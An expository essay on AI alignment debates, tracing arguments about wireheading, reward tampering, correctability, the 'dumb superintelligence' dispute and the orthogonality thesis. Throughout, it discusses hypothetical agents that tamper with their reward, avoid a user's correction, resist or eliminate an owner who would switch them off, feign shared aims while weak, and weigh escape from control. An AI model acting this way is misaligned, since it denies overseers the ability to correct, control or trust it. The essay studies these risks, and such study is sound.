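Ring and Orseau give a reason to think that a wireheading agent could be dangerous. In the second half of their paper, the agent's own code is part of the world, where other things can change it. Their reinforcement learner can use the box to fix its reward at 1 while still receiving accurate information about everything else. It can then lose reward only if something replaces its code with a program that doesn't do this. In the simple case they analyse, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. Such an agent would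 have a motive to hide from threats or eliminate them, including an owner who means to switch it off.

### Agents that judge by their present goals

People often turn down this kind of bargain. Bill Hibbard, whose happiness-loving machine Yudkowsky had criticized, used his dogs to explain why. He couldn't see or hear them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and fairly happy. He wanted them to be happy, and a device that showed him happy dogs would have been no use to him, because he judged their happiness by his beliefs about the world, which went well beyond what he could sense at that moment.

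*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed agents that first infer a model of the world from their actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the state of the world in that model. In one of the paper's two worked examples, an agent uses a sensor to watch a switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its setting for four steps, then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point each time it correctly guesses the next setting. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of every four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. It can also override its sensor and show itself whatever it likes, but then it would lose track of the real switch and its average would fall to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

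The result depends entirely on what the score refers to. An equally intelligent agent that scored a point for matching what its sensor showed could have set the sensor to agree with every guess and averaged 1. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the contrast more generally. A utility function that depends only on the modelled state of the world gives an agent no incentive to delude itself, while one that depends on the reward the agent receives strongly favours a delusion that fixes the reward at its maximum.

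Hibbard proved that the agent won't rewrite its utility function so that everything pleases it, provided that nothing in the world can read or alter its program and that it changes itself only for a definite gain. The agent judges the plan to rewrite itself by its present utility function, which gives a low value to a future where it no longer cares about the switch and so guesses badly. The proof also applies to an agent that maximises perceived reward, but that agent fools its senses while keeping its utility function. To prevent this, an agent's goals must stay the same and also be about the world.

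Greater intelligence helps Hibbard's agent because a more accurate model leads to better choices, which gives the agent a reason to keep its observations accurate. But its designers have to define the utility function in terms of a model the agent hasn't learned yet. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designers have to describe John Smith and his health well enough for the agent to find them in its model, and Hibbard acknowledged that the description might match nothing. It might also match the wrong thing, as Yudkowsky had argued about smiles. Even with a good description, an agent with a bad model will make harmful mistakes. On the web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines shooting himself because he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

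### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues studied what happens when people need to correct an agent's reward function after the agent has started work. In their example, an agent moves around a small grid with rocks and diamonds. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, she corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

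An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up the rewards it will actually receive, using whatever function is in force at the time:

Σ R(*S*ₜ; Θₜ).

Here *S*ₜ is the state of the grid at time *t*, and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. This agent sets both payments to +1 and collects everything. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested a remedy in 2007, which is to have the agent judge all future states by the function it has now:

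Σ R(*S*ₜ; Θ_now).

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. The ordinary agent gets 3 points by tampering. An agent that judges by its current, mistaken reward function scores the same outcome as 2 − 1 = 1 and collecting only the rocks as 2, so it has no incentive to tamper.

The agent may have no interest in being corrected either. If it expects to act on whatever reward function it has later, it avoids the user, because it foresees that meeting her would make it collect diamonds, which would be a loss under its present function. Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with others that treat correction differently.

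| Agent | How it ranks futures | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | By the reward it will receive | Sets both payments to +1 and collects everything |
| Present function, plans for later changes | By its present function, knowing that its later self may follow another | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Present function, ignores later changes | By its present function, as if that function would control all its later choices | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
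| Learner | By what the user really wants, with her correction as evidence | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

All four agents can have the same knowledge of the grid. The second agent keeps away from the user because it knows she is about to correct a mistake, so better foresight makes it harder to correct. The third agent accepts correction only because its planning leaves out a fact about its own future.

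The learner looks most attractive because it seeks correction. Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, it has no reason to influence what the user tells it except to make it more informative. They point out that even this could go badly, for instance if the agent interrogated her by force. The agent also relies on its designers' account of how her behaviour reveals what she wants. If that account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes another risk, that an agent still learning what to value will steer the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy. A household agent unsure whether its owner wants a clean house or just a quiet evening might get her to ask for the quiet evening.

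The results in the table depend on assumptions that may not hold in real systems. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it would cooperate. Fake observations need a separate remedy, and for this Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard by calculating reward from the agent's beliefs, which the reward function must then interpret correctly. For example, an agent might record 90 percent confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1) and, after further training, record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

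Everitt and colleagues say that their designs remove incentives to tamper with the reward but don't supply a good reward function. For example, an agent that judges the future by a fixed but mistaken idea of diamonds will leave its reward alone and collect stones that aren't diamonds.

### One improved component

These models assume that all of an agent's abilities improve together. The researcher Stuart Armstrong considered what might happen if only one part of an agent improved. He divided an agent into parts that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict their results, rate those results and choose the highest-rated plan. The ratings concern the real world, as Hibbard recommended, so the agent as a whole has no reason to wirehead.

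Now suppose the part that chooses actions becomes far more capable than the rest and in effect seeks high ratings. It could learn to predict the part that gives them, and might then choose actions that lead this part to give inflated ratings later, or that rewire it altogether. The rating part still applies the original standard to whatever reaches it, but the agent ends up wireheading because one component has deceived another. Armstrong also described a less dramatic failure, in which extra power pushes a component beyond the range where its rules of thumb work. A predictor with a rough idea of what a human is might start classifying rocks and waterfalls as people.

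This kind of deception requires the choosing part to have a goal that depends on future ratings. If training rewards it only for picking the best of the plans it is given, it gains nothing by corrupting later ratings. Armstrong's case is therefore a warning about how engineers train components. He didn't show that such deception is likely, but giving the whole agent a sound utility function may not be enough when its parts have been trained separately.

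### Is reward the objective?

Hibbard's remedy requires designers to specify which features of the world matter. If they can't, they may have to teach the agent its goal by rewarding it when things go well. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent taught this way would probably take control of its reward.

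Michael Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* by imagining a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. The box solves the problem of measuring goodness, but the number still has to reach the agent. The agent's makers therefore point a camera at the screen, and software reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward.

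The agent has to learn whether its reward depends on the number on the screen or the number in front of the camera. The two numbers have always been the same, so everything the agent has seen fits both hypotheses. It could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the screen shows 0.4. The reward would be 1, which would support the camera hypothesis. A more intelligent agent would think of this test sooner and be less likely to misread the result.

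Cohen and colleagues hold that no observation can refute the idea that the designers were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, even though the designers would say they meant the screen. The researchers also expect the agent to keep acting after it has the card in place, since it could always make its supply of reward a little more secure. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they conclude that, under their assumptions, such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

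One remedy Cohen and colleagues discuss is to make the agent short-sighted. In the earlier example, an agent that never looks more than 12 steps ahead has no reason to seize the signal, but it would also be little use for work that takes longer than that to produce results. Another remedy is to have the agent imitate people instead of maximising anything. Cohen and colleagues have reservations about all the approaches they consider.

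In the same year, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents are not, in general, trying to get reward. He was writing mainly about methods that use reward to adjust a neural network directly, without having the network search for the actions that will bring the most reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to give reward each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is mostly processing facts about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up.

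Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. It sees that if it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in bins. Since it now wants rubbish in bins, it leaves the button alone. Hibbard's agent reasons the same way, except that the robot's goal came from training rather than being written down by someone. Similarly, Turner thinks most people avoid hard drugs because they can see that addiction would turn them against things they now care about.

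Turner argued that this view is compatible with the theorems guaranteeing that a learning algorithm will eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Those theorems assume that the algorithm tries every option often enough. A robot that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself, so a real robot may never discover what pressing the button is like. Selecting agents for high reward also does not ensure that they want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people have that as their main aim.

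Cohen and Turner agree more than their conclusions suggest, since Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, and Cohen's argument does not apply to an agent that never chooses by predicted reward. They disagree about whether training by reward produces an agent whose objective is reward. Cohen assumes this by defining a reinforcement learner as a program that learns how its actions lead to reward and then selects actions to maximise it. Turner treats it as an open question about what training does to a network, and his answer is that it usually doesn't happen.

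Turner's argument shows that wireheading doesn't follow from the meaning of "reinforcement learning", but his robot's training record can't show which goal it has learned. If the trainer has pressed the button ten thousand times, always for rubbish in a bin, then "get rubbish into bins" and "get the button pressed" have earned exactly the same reward. Turner expected the first to win largely because a robot would deal with rubbish long before it had a concept of reward. A language model, though, learns about reward from text before anyone starts rewarding it. Turner later acknowledged that he had overlooked this and came to think that agents that pursue reward were likelier than he had supposed, though he still didn't expect ordinary training alone to produce them.

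*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several motives besides these two that would do well in training. For instance, a model might want developers to select it for deployment, and be willing to give up reward for that. Experiments on trained models can help to tell such motives apart, but a robot that leaves its reward signal alone isn't necessarily safe. If it wants rubbish in bins, it has a reason to take the button away from its trainer, who could otherwise use it to change what the robot wants.

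## 2012–2021: the dispute over the "dumb superintelligence"

The agents in these models predict the world very well and pursue whatever objective their designers wrote down, however foolish. Richard Loosemore, the AI researcher who attacked Yudkowsky's argument about "Do What I Mean", thought that no dangerous machine could work like that. He first said so in a 2012 essay, when the idea of such machines had begun to spread beyond specialists. As Loosemore recounts, the psychologist Gary Marcus had warned in the *New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. In another version, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, a superintelligence rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

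Loosemore called such a machine a dumb superintelligence. It is supposed to be able to outwit the whole human race, yet also to think it can "make humans happy" with a plan that every human being is begging it not to carry out. To think that, it would have to miss nearly everything people know about happiness, including that they expect a say in it and may not want as much of it as possible. Yet when people try to switch it off, the same machine is supposed to anticipate their every move, which takes an equally subtle understanding of how they think. Loosemore wanted to know why it would understand people so badly when trying to make them happy and so well in everything else.

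Loosemore distinguished this from a simpler argument, that an AI too dumb to understand an instruction to be friendly is too dumb to be dangerous. That argument is weak because a machine can do great harm while understanding very little. Wiener's war-gaming program, for example, could destroy a country without understanding what a country was. Loosemore's own argument was about consistency. He expected an AI that reasoned this badly about happiness to reason badly about much else, and so to be unable to outwit anyone. People who disagreed would have to explain why the failure would be confined to one subject.

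### The genie that understands

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, imagined someone who summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that this can't have happened, because an AI too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it would not be a superintelligence, and nobody made this one malicious. Bensinger thinks the wisher has overlooked the possibility that the AI understood the wish perfectly but did not care what the wisher meant.

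His argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, probably better than they do themselves.
2. It acts on its goals, and understanding what somebody meant does not turn that into one of its goals.
3. Its goals come from its *seed*, the first program, which people write and which then improves itself.
4. When people write the seed, the superintelligence does not exist yet, so it can't tell them what to write.
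5. If the seed's goals are wrong, the mature system will know that its makers regret them, but this gives it no reason to change them.

Bensinger concludes that people have to get the crucial part of the seed right without the superintelligence's help. Yudkowsky had already made the second point in his argument with Hibbard about smiling faces. Bensinger uses the fourth point, about timing, to answer anyone who hopes to leave the hard part to the machine.

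Programmers might try to avoid this problem by instructing the seed AI to adopt good values once it is clever enough to know what they are. As with "Do What I Mean", they could get this instruction wrong, since neither they nor the seed AI could yet define good values exactly. They would have to list signs by which the AI could recognise such values. For example, if they told it to look for the values that most people endorse when asked, it might adopt the ones that people are most easily persuaded to endorse.

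Bensinger also doubted that programmers would find it easier to make a machine understand language than to give it good values directly. To know what a request means, a machine may need to know what the speaker wants, so making it understand language could include much of the work of giving it good values. A machine that understood a command would still have to decide how to carry it out, and many of the ways it could do so might cause harm.

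He expected AI to become powerful before anyone solved this, partly because far more people were working on making AI capable than on this problem. Intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with slightly wrong goals would still have a reason to become more intelligent, but not to become kinder. Intelligence is also easier to improve in small steps. A program that rewrites itself can measure whether the new version runs faster, but it has no such test for its answers to moral dilemmas. The seed only has to be good at programming to start the process, and that skill does not necessarily make it good at moral philosophy.

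The first two steps describe a possible machine and answer Loosemore's question about what confines the failure. The AI understands happiness correctly, since it knows what people want as well as it knows how they will try to stop it, but it doesn't choose its plans according to what they want.

The step about timing is true as it stands, but the conclusion needs something more. There may be a stage between the seed and the superintelligence when the system already understands people well and its makers can still change its objective. They could then use what it has learned to write a better one. Bensinger worried that the AI would become too fast, powerful or complicated to control reliably, which would leave them little or no time for this. That is a forecast about how AI will develop, and it does not follow from the fact that the seed comes first. (Language models later gave people a reason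 to reopen the question.)

### Whose goal was it?

Loosemore complained that Bensinger had answered an argument Loosemore had disowned, and he restated his own. Suppose an AI tells its makers what kind of results its goal is meant to bring about, and they agree that its code fits the description. Later, the code recommends an action that contradicts every part of that description. Loosemore thought that a sensibly designed AI would treat this as evidence of a fault and shut the code down for adjustment. In his view, the AI would not try to get around this check, because checking its plans against the description would be part of its goal.

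A critic answered that such an AI never had the goal it described. Its early description might have been too simple, or its makers might not have understood the code, so an action that contradicts the description may still fit the code exactly. Another critic imagined a robot whose goal is to fetch a banana that several people are guarding. If it has no resources, it talks to the guards. If it has some money, it buys the banana, and if somebody gives it a plasma cannon, it shoots the guards. Anyone who had watched it bargain might think it had malfunctioned, though its goal is the same.

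Loosemore thought this changed the subject, because the stories he was attacking were about engineers who had done their best and an AI that sincerely tried to make people happy. The text supports him, since the MIRI version describes a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity". A machine with those motivations would not force people into jars. The story should have described a machine with a goal that its makers mistook for benevolence. That correction makes the story consistent, but its plausibility then depends on how likely the makers are to make the mistake and not notice it.

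### Bostrom's thesis and his perverse genies

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes Bensinger's second step. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

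In the thesis, "intelligence" means only skill at prediction and planning. Bostrom illustrates this narrow sense with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

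He treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever ability it takes to grasp them. Defining intelligence this narrowly protects the thesis from many objections, but it also limits what the thesis can show, because it leaves open whether an AI that matched people at everything they do would be intelligent only in this sense.

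The thesis alone does not imply that an AI would keep a bad goal. Bostrom has a separate argument for that, which supports Bensinger's last step. Like Hibbard's agent that watched a switch, an agent would judge any change of goal by its present goal, so it usually has a reason to resist. Other considerations can outweigh this reason. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or drop part of a goal that takes up too much storage and rarely matters. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Bostrom suggests that people let their goals drift partly because they don't know exactly what those goals are.

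In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called what the genies do *perverse instantiation*. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 12* describes it as an AI doing what you ask, when the most effective way to do it turns out to be unforeseen and destructive. An AI whose goal is to make us happy might implant electrodes in our brains. Bostrom thought it could meet that goal even more effectively by copying our minds into a computer, recording one minute of ecstasy and replaying it forever.

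He expected readers to object that a superintelligence would know we hadn't meant that. He replied, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal is to make us happy, as its code defines this, not to do what the programmers had in mind when they wrote it. It would care about what they meant only as a means to something else, such as pretending to share their aims while it was still weak.

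People were still arguing about this passage in 2025. In *Varieties of Doom*, the writer John David Pressman argued against Bostrom that AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent. Readers objected that Bostrom had explicitly said the AI may understand. Pressman explained that he meant an earlier moment, when the AI acquires its goal. Bostrom's programmers have to define happiness in a programming language, down to mathematical operations and memory addresses, before the machine has learned anything. If the machine had already contained a good representation of happiness, they could have used that, and the goal might not have been wrong. Pressman inferred that Bostrom had expected the machine to develop this representation too late for the programmers to use it.

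The readers were right that the sentence concerns a mature superintelligence. Pressman was right that the danger Bostrom describes, like Bensinger's argument, depends on when the machine gains that understanding. But a machine can contain a good representation of happiness that nobody knows how to find or connect to its objective. Pressman thought that doing this was still tricky, though it had once looked impossible even in principle.

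### Logic and weak constraints

In his 2014 paper, Loosemore traced the frightening stories to an assumption that people would build AI to a design he called "canonical logical AI". Such a system stores knowledge as statements made of symbols, each with a clear meaning, and gives every statement a degree of truth. It derives new statements from old ones by rule. A separate part contains goal statements, breaks them into smaller goals, and applies a utility function.

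Loosemore contrasted this with what he called swarm relaxation, in which a large number of simple elements, which may mean nothing individually, keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A constraint is weak if the system can violate it when enough others conflict with it. People seem to do something similar when they read a smudged word, using the neighbouring letters and the rest of the sentence to work out whether a blot is an *a* or an *o*. He expected such a system to handle its goals in the same way, so that no single statement would decide what it did.

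A simplified example shows why this might help. Suppose a system judges whether a plan makes people happy by adding up four scores, each from −1 to 1: the pleasure the plan gives them, whether they chose it, whether they approve of it, and its effect on their friendships and work.

| Plan | Pleasure | Choice | Approval | Friendships and work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory dopamine drip | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
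| Shorter working week | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

A system that considered only pleasure would choose the drip, while one that considered all four would choose the shorter week. The result still depends on the weights. If pleasure counts eight times as much as each of the others, the drip scores 8 − 3 = 5 and the shorter week scores 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. Having many constraints makes it less likely that one mistake will decide the outcome, but the balance between them, whether set by designers or by training, still has to be roughly right.

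Loosemore noted that nobody had built a logical AI with human-level general intelligence, while about seven billion constraint-relaxation intelligences, namely people, already existed. This was a good reason not to treat the logical design's behaviour as inevitable, but a poorer reason to trust the constraint-relaxation design. In a discussion of the paper, posted online as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, one reader pointed out that some of those seven billion people would kill you for inconveniencing them. The reader added that human brains are very much alike, so people's behaviour is weak evidence of how a quite different mind would turn out.

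Loosemore also replied to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that has to satisfy its programmers and does so by rewiring their brains. He asked how an AI that must consult its programmers before it acts could rewire them without first consulting them about the rewiring. Yudkowsky had assumed that the AI would put efficiency first, but Loosemore thought designers could easily give efficiency a much lower priority. This is a fair answer to the example, because a rule that the AI must ask first would also apply to rewiring.

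The rule works only if the AI can tell what it should ask about. Loosemore suggested that it could first consider whether a plan gives people a choice or forces something on them and, if it forces something on them, consult a sample of them. A reader replied that the AI's concept of force might match ours in every example anyone had tried and still differ in a case that mattered, such as psychological manipulation. Loosemore answered that a system of weak constraints would connect manipulation with deception, deception with harm, and harm with unfriendliness, so nobody would have to add the case by hand. This is a plausible account of how a machine might learn a rich concept. But others could not check whether his design worked, because he kept most of it private, saying that the mechanisms that made it safe would also make it very powerful.

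### Doubting one's reasoning and doubting one's goal

Loosemore also made an argument that he called the heart of the paper. He said that people who tell these stories assume an AI would follow a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", treating its conclusions as final even if the evidence suggests that its reasoning has gone wrong.

Loosemore argued that an intelligent machine would know that many of its concepts are vague, that some of its probabilities are wrong, and that it often has to stop a search before considering everything. It would also know that engineers make mistakes when they build reasoning systems, and its programmers could point to the dopamine plan as an obvious result of such a mistake. He argued that a machine that knew all this and still ignored its programmers would contain a contradiction too large for any superintelligence to tolerate. He predicted that it would notice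 the contradiction and redesign itself around weak constraints, which would also make it safe.

His critics replied that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had never assumed such a doctrine. The AI in their stories revises its beliefs when people protest, learning that they are horrified and that its programmers consider its goal a mistake. It may readily admit that it could be wrong about brain chemistry, and take advice on the subject. But it doesn't conclude that it should want something else, because its goal is not a belief and so no evidence can show it to be false. One critic suggested that Loosemore should have called the doctrine "goal infallibility".

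In an analogy from the online discussion of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, engineers build a faulty arithmetic routine into an AI. The AI checks its answers with the same routine, so it gets the same wrong results. The analogy works only if the AI has no other way to check. If the routine gave 54 for seven times eight, an AI that could add correctly by some other means might add up eight sevens, get 56 and discover the fault. A utility function is more like the case with no second method, since the AI uses it to compare all plans, including a plan to replace it.

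Another reader gave a real example of a program correctly solving the wrong problem. The mathematician George Dantzig once had a computer work out a weight-loss diet for him, and it called for 500 gallons of vinegar. The calculation was sound, but Dantzig had left something out of his description of a good diet. His wife Anne was able to see the result and laugh at it before anyone followed it. The reader was more worried about systems that act too quickly for anyone to check their plans first.

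Loosemore answered that he had only meant the doctrine as a name for the behaviour in the stories. On his account, the AI need not explicitly believe that it is infallible. It knows that bad programming produced its plan and what the plan will do, but carries it out as though its planner were always right. He reported that Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers he criticised, had readily agreed that the doctrine was implicit in the kind of AI they were discussing. But if the doctrine is only a name for this behaviour, Omohundro's agreement does not show that the behaviour is contradictory.

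Loosemore illustrated the contradiction with an AI gardener whose goal is to pick some strawberries. Its planner decides that it must use a flamethrower. The AI knows that the kitchen will receive smears of charcoal, and it can hear the people in the kitchen shouting. He thought a superintelligence would surely conclude that something was wrong with the plan.

It would, because a gardener that wants strawberries fails by its own standard if it burns them. That reason does not carry over to the dopamine drip, because whether the drip fails in the same way depends on the AI's actual goal.

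| What the AI's objective ranks highly | Plan | What the AI predicts | Is the plan a mistake by that objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked strawberries | Flamethrower | Charcoal | Yes |
| A measured level of pleasure | Dopamine drip | Very high readings and universal protest | No |
| What people mean by being happy | Dopamine drip | Universal protest | Yes |

Loosemore pictures an AI with the goal in the last row, while his critics picture one with the goal in the row above. Both are right about the AI they picture. An AI with the last goal would treat a protest as evidence that it had misunderstood happiness, so better reasoning would make it safer. An AI whose only goal is high readings would treat a protest as an obstacle at most.

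Loosemore also argued that a machine capable of such an absurd mistake would have made others like it throughout its development. He agreed that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour in the stories, but thought they would produce it so often that no system built on them could learn enough about the world to become dangerous. This is a good objection to a machine that reasons badly in general, but a weaker one to a machine that reasons well about a bad goal. A machine whose goal was high pleasure readings would have every reason to learn chemistry and psychology. While it was too weak to put anyone on a drip, it might do best by telling good jokes, and its makers would see a helpful machine. They would probably find and repair the more obvious faults during development, though, so the argument gives some reason to think that crude versions of the story are unlikely.

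Some readers accused Loosemore of defining the problem away by refusing to call any machine that made this mistake superintelligent. He replied that the accusation fails if there are substantive reasons to put the two kinds of machine in different categories. He could point to the difference between a system that applies everything it knows to its goals and one that does not. But this is a difference in design, and the second kind might still be much better than people at predicting the world and achieving its goals.

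His more promising suggestion was to give the AI no final goals, so that it could reconsider any of its aims in light of everything else it knew. This proposal does not depend on the contradiction he alleged, and neither Bensinger nor Bostrom had shown that such an AI was impossible. Its weakness is that the AI might revise its aims badly. A critic observed that nobody could tell what aims the AI would have after many revisions. To prevent this, designers would have to say something about which revisions count as improvements, which brings back much of the original problem.

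### Pinker and the stupid paperclip maker

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought a similar objection to a much larger audience. In an article excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he wrote that a system that obsessively made paperclips, oblivious to goals such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". He added that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power.

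"Oblivious" can mean that the system does not know about the other goals or that it does not act on them, and only the first is a lack of intelligence. Pinker had drawn nearly the same distinction in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he wrote that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He wanted to show that clever machines need not want to rule the world. But if goals are separate from intelligence, clever machines also need not want to spare people, and wanting only paperclips is not a sign of low intelligence.

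This does not affect his other claim, about what a sophisticated society would build. That claim is about people, and would be reassuring if developers could always tell what a system was pursuing before they gave it any power.

### Two senses of intelligence

Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence left a gap in the argument that AI is dangerous, and the Eindhoven philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon tried to exploit it in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Together, the two premises are supposed to show that AI could cause human extinction.

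Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true if read sympathetically, but that the two use "intelligence" differently. The first relies on *general* intelligence, the ability to do what people can do, only much better. The second relies on *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

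They then try to use one sense of "intelligence" in both premises. Suppose that sense is general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, decide that some are not worth having, and act on that. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. A machine that greatly exceeded people in virtually every domain should be at least as good at this, so it is no longer obvious that the machine could have just any goal.

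Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. The Go program AlphaGo had a great deal of that, but it was no threat because it could not consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. People do this all the time. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may remember that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up one battle to win the war.

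Their best point is about where this widening would stop. They imagine a much improved Go program and list thoughts that believers in the danger expect it to have, such as that it can't win if somebody turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Then they list thoughts that it apparently never has, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go. The line between the two lists looks arbitrary to them. They ask why a program that can work out that its power supply is relevant can't also work out that it's relevant to ask whether its goal is any good.

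This argument is better than Loosemore's because it does not require the dangerous machine to contradict itself. It raises the question of why a mind that sees so much would miss one particular thing.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because a machine is dangerous due to its ability to achieve its goals in the world at large, which is what instrumental intelligence means. He could think of no kind of intelligence that did not serve some goal.

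He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and supposed that it sometimes would. But like Bostrom, he expected it to judge any new goal by the one it already had. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would usually keep the goal it had.

A paperclip maximiser might agree to change its goal in unusual situations. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and can read its code. The captor threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip within reach unless it changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser agrees because this would result in more paperclips than refusing. But if it could make 10²⁰ paperclips by escaping, and would get none if it failed,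 it should refuse whenever it put its chance of escape above one in a thousand.

Häggström responds to the two lists of thoughts by pointing out that an "accessible" thought can be either one that the AI is able to consider or one that it is able to conclude is true. A superintelligence can consider any thought that people can, but greater intelligence makes some false conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. A Go program whose only goal is to win can consider the statement that killing everyone has negative utility. But if killing everyone makes no difference to the number of games won, the statement is false by the program's standard, and the program rejects it.

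This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. The program would think about its power supply because doing so helps it win, but it has no reason to act on the thought that winning is unimportant, since concluding that would not help it win. The argument for danger can therefore use the same meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Müller and Cannon are still right that great skill at a narrow task is not enough, and that anyone who predicts danger has to explain how a machine will come to apply its skill to the wider world.

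Häggström's reply assumes, however, that the AI has a final goal and judges everything by it, including the goal itself. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maker could not simply see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it changed its mind, its goal could never have been to maximise paperclips, and must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He later conceded that this argument was somewhat circular, since it takes for granted that stable final goals are possible. The argument also makes his claim nearly impossible to refute, because any change of goal would just show that the original goal had been misdescribed. But a change in what a machine does need not reveal its original goal. If the paperclip maker crashed, that would not show that its goal had been to crash.

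People are a difficult case for his argument. They change their aims after reflection, which he attributed to confusion about what their final goals are, if they have any. But people were also the best available example of general intelligence. If they manage without a fixed final goal, an equally capable machine might too, and the argument about paperclips would not apply to it. He had shown how a machine with a fixed goal would decide whether to keep that goal, but neither he nor Müller and Cannon had shown whether advanced machines would have one.

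### If morality is objective

Intelligence might also lead to good goals if an AI discovered that killing people really is wrong, by a standard that does not depend on what it happens to want. Häggström points out that this requires three things to be true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act accordingly. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute all three parts of it.

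Müller and Cannon discuss the third requirement when they consider how somebody might rescue the argument for danger. An AI could see that its goal was wrong and have no motivation to change it, much as people sometimes know what they ought to do and don't do it. They think this is possible but needs a defence. They ask, for instance, whether a superintelligence without motivation would be a threat at all. That question does not address the case at issue, because a paperclip maximiser has plenty of motivation and lacks only the moral kind.

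Häggström doubts the tall order but does not rule it out, so he treats it as a matter of probability. Suppose someone gives each of the three requirements a 50 percent chance and considers them independent. The probability that all three hold is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If this person would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, and thinks there would be none if the tall order held, the risk falls to 8.75 percent. To consider the risk negligible, this person would have to be almost certain that all three requirements hold.

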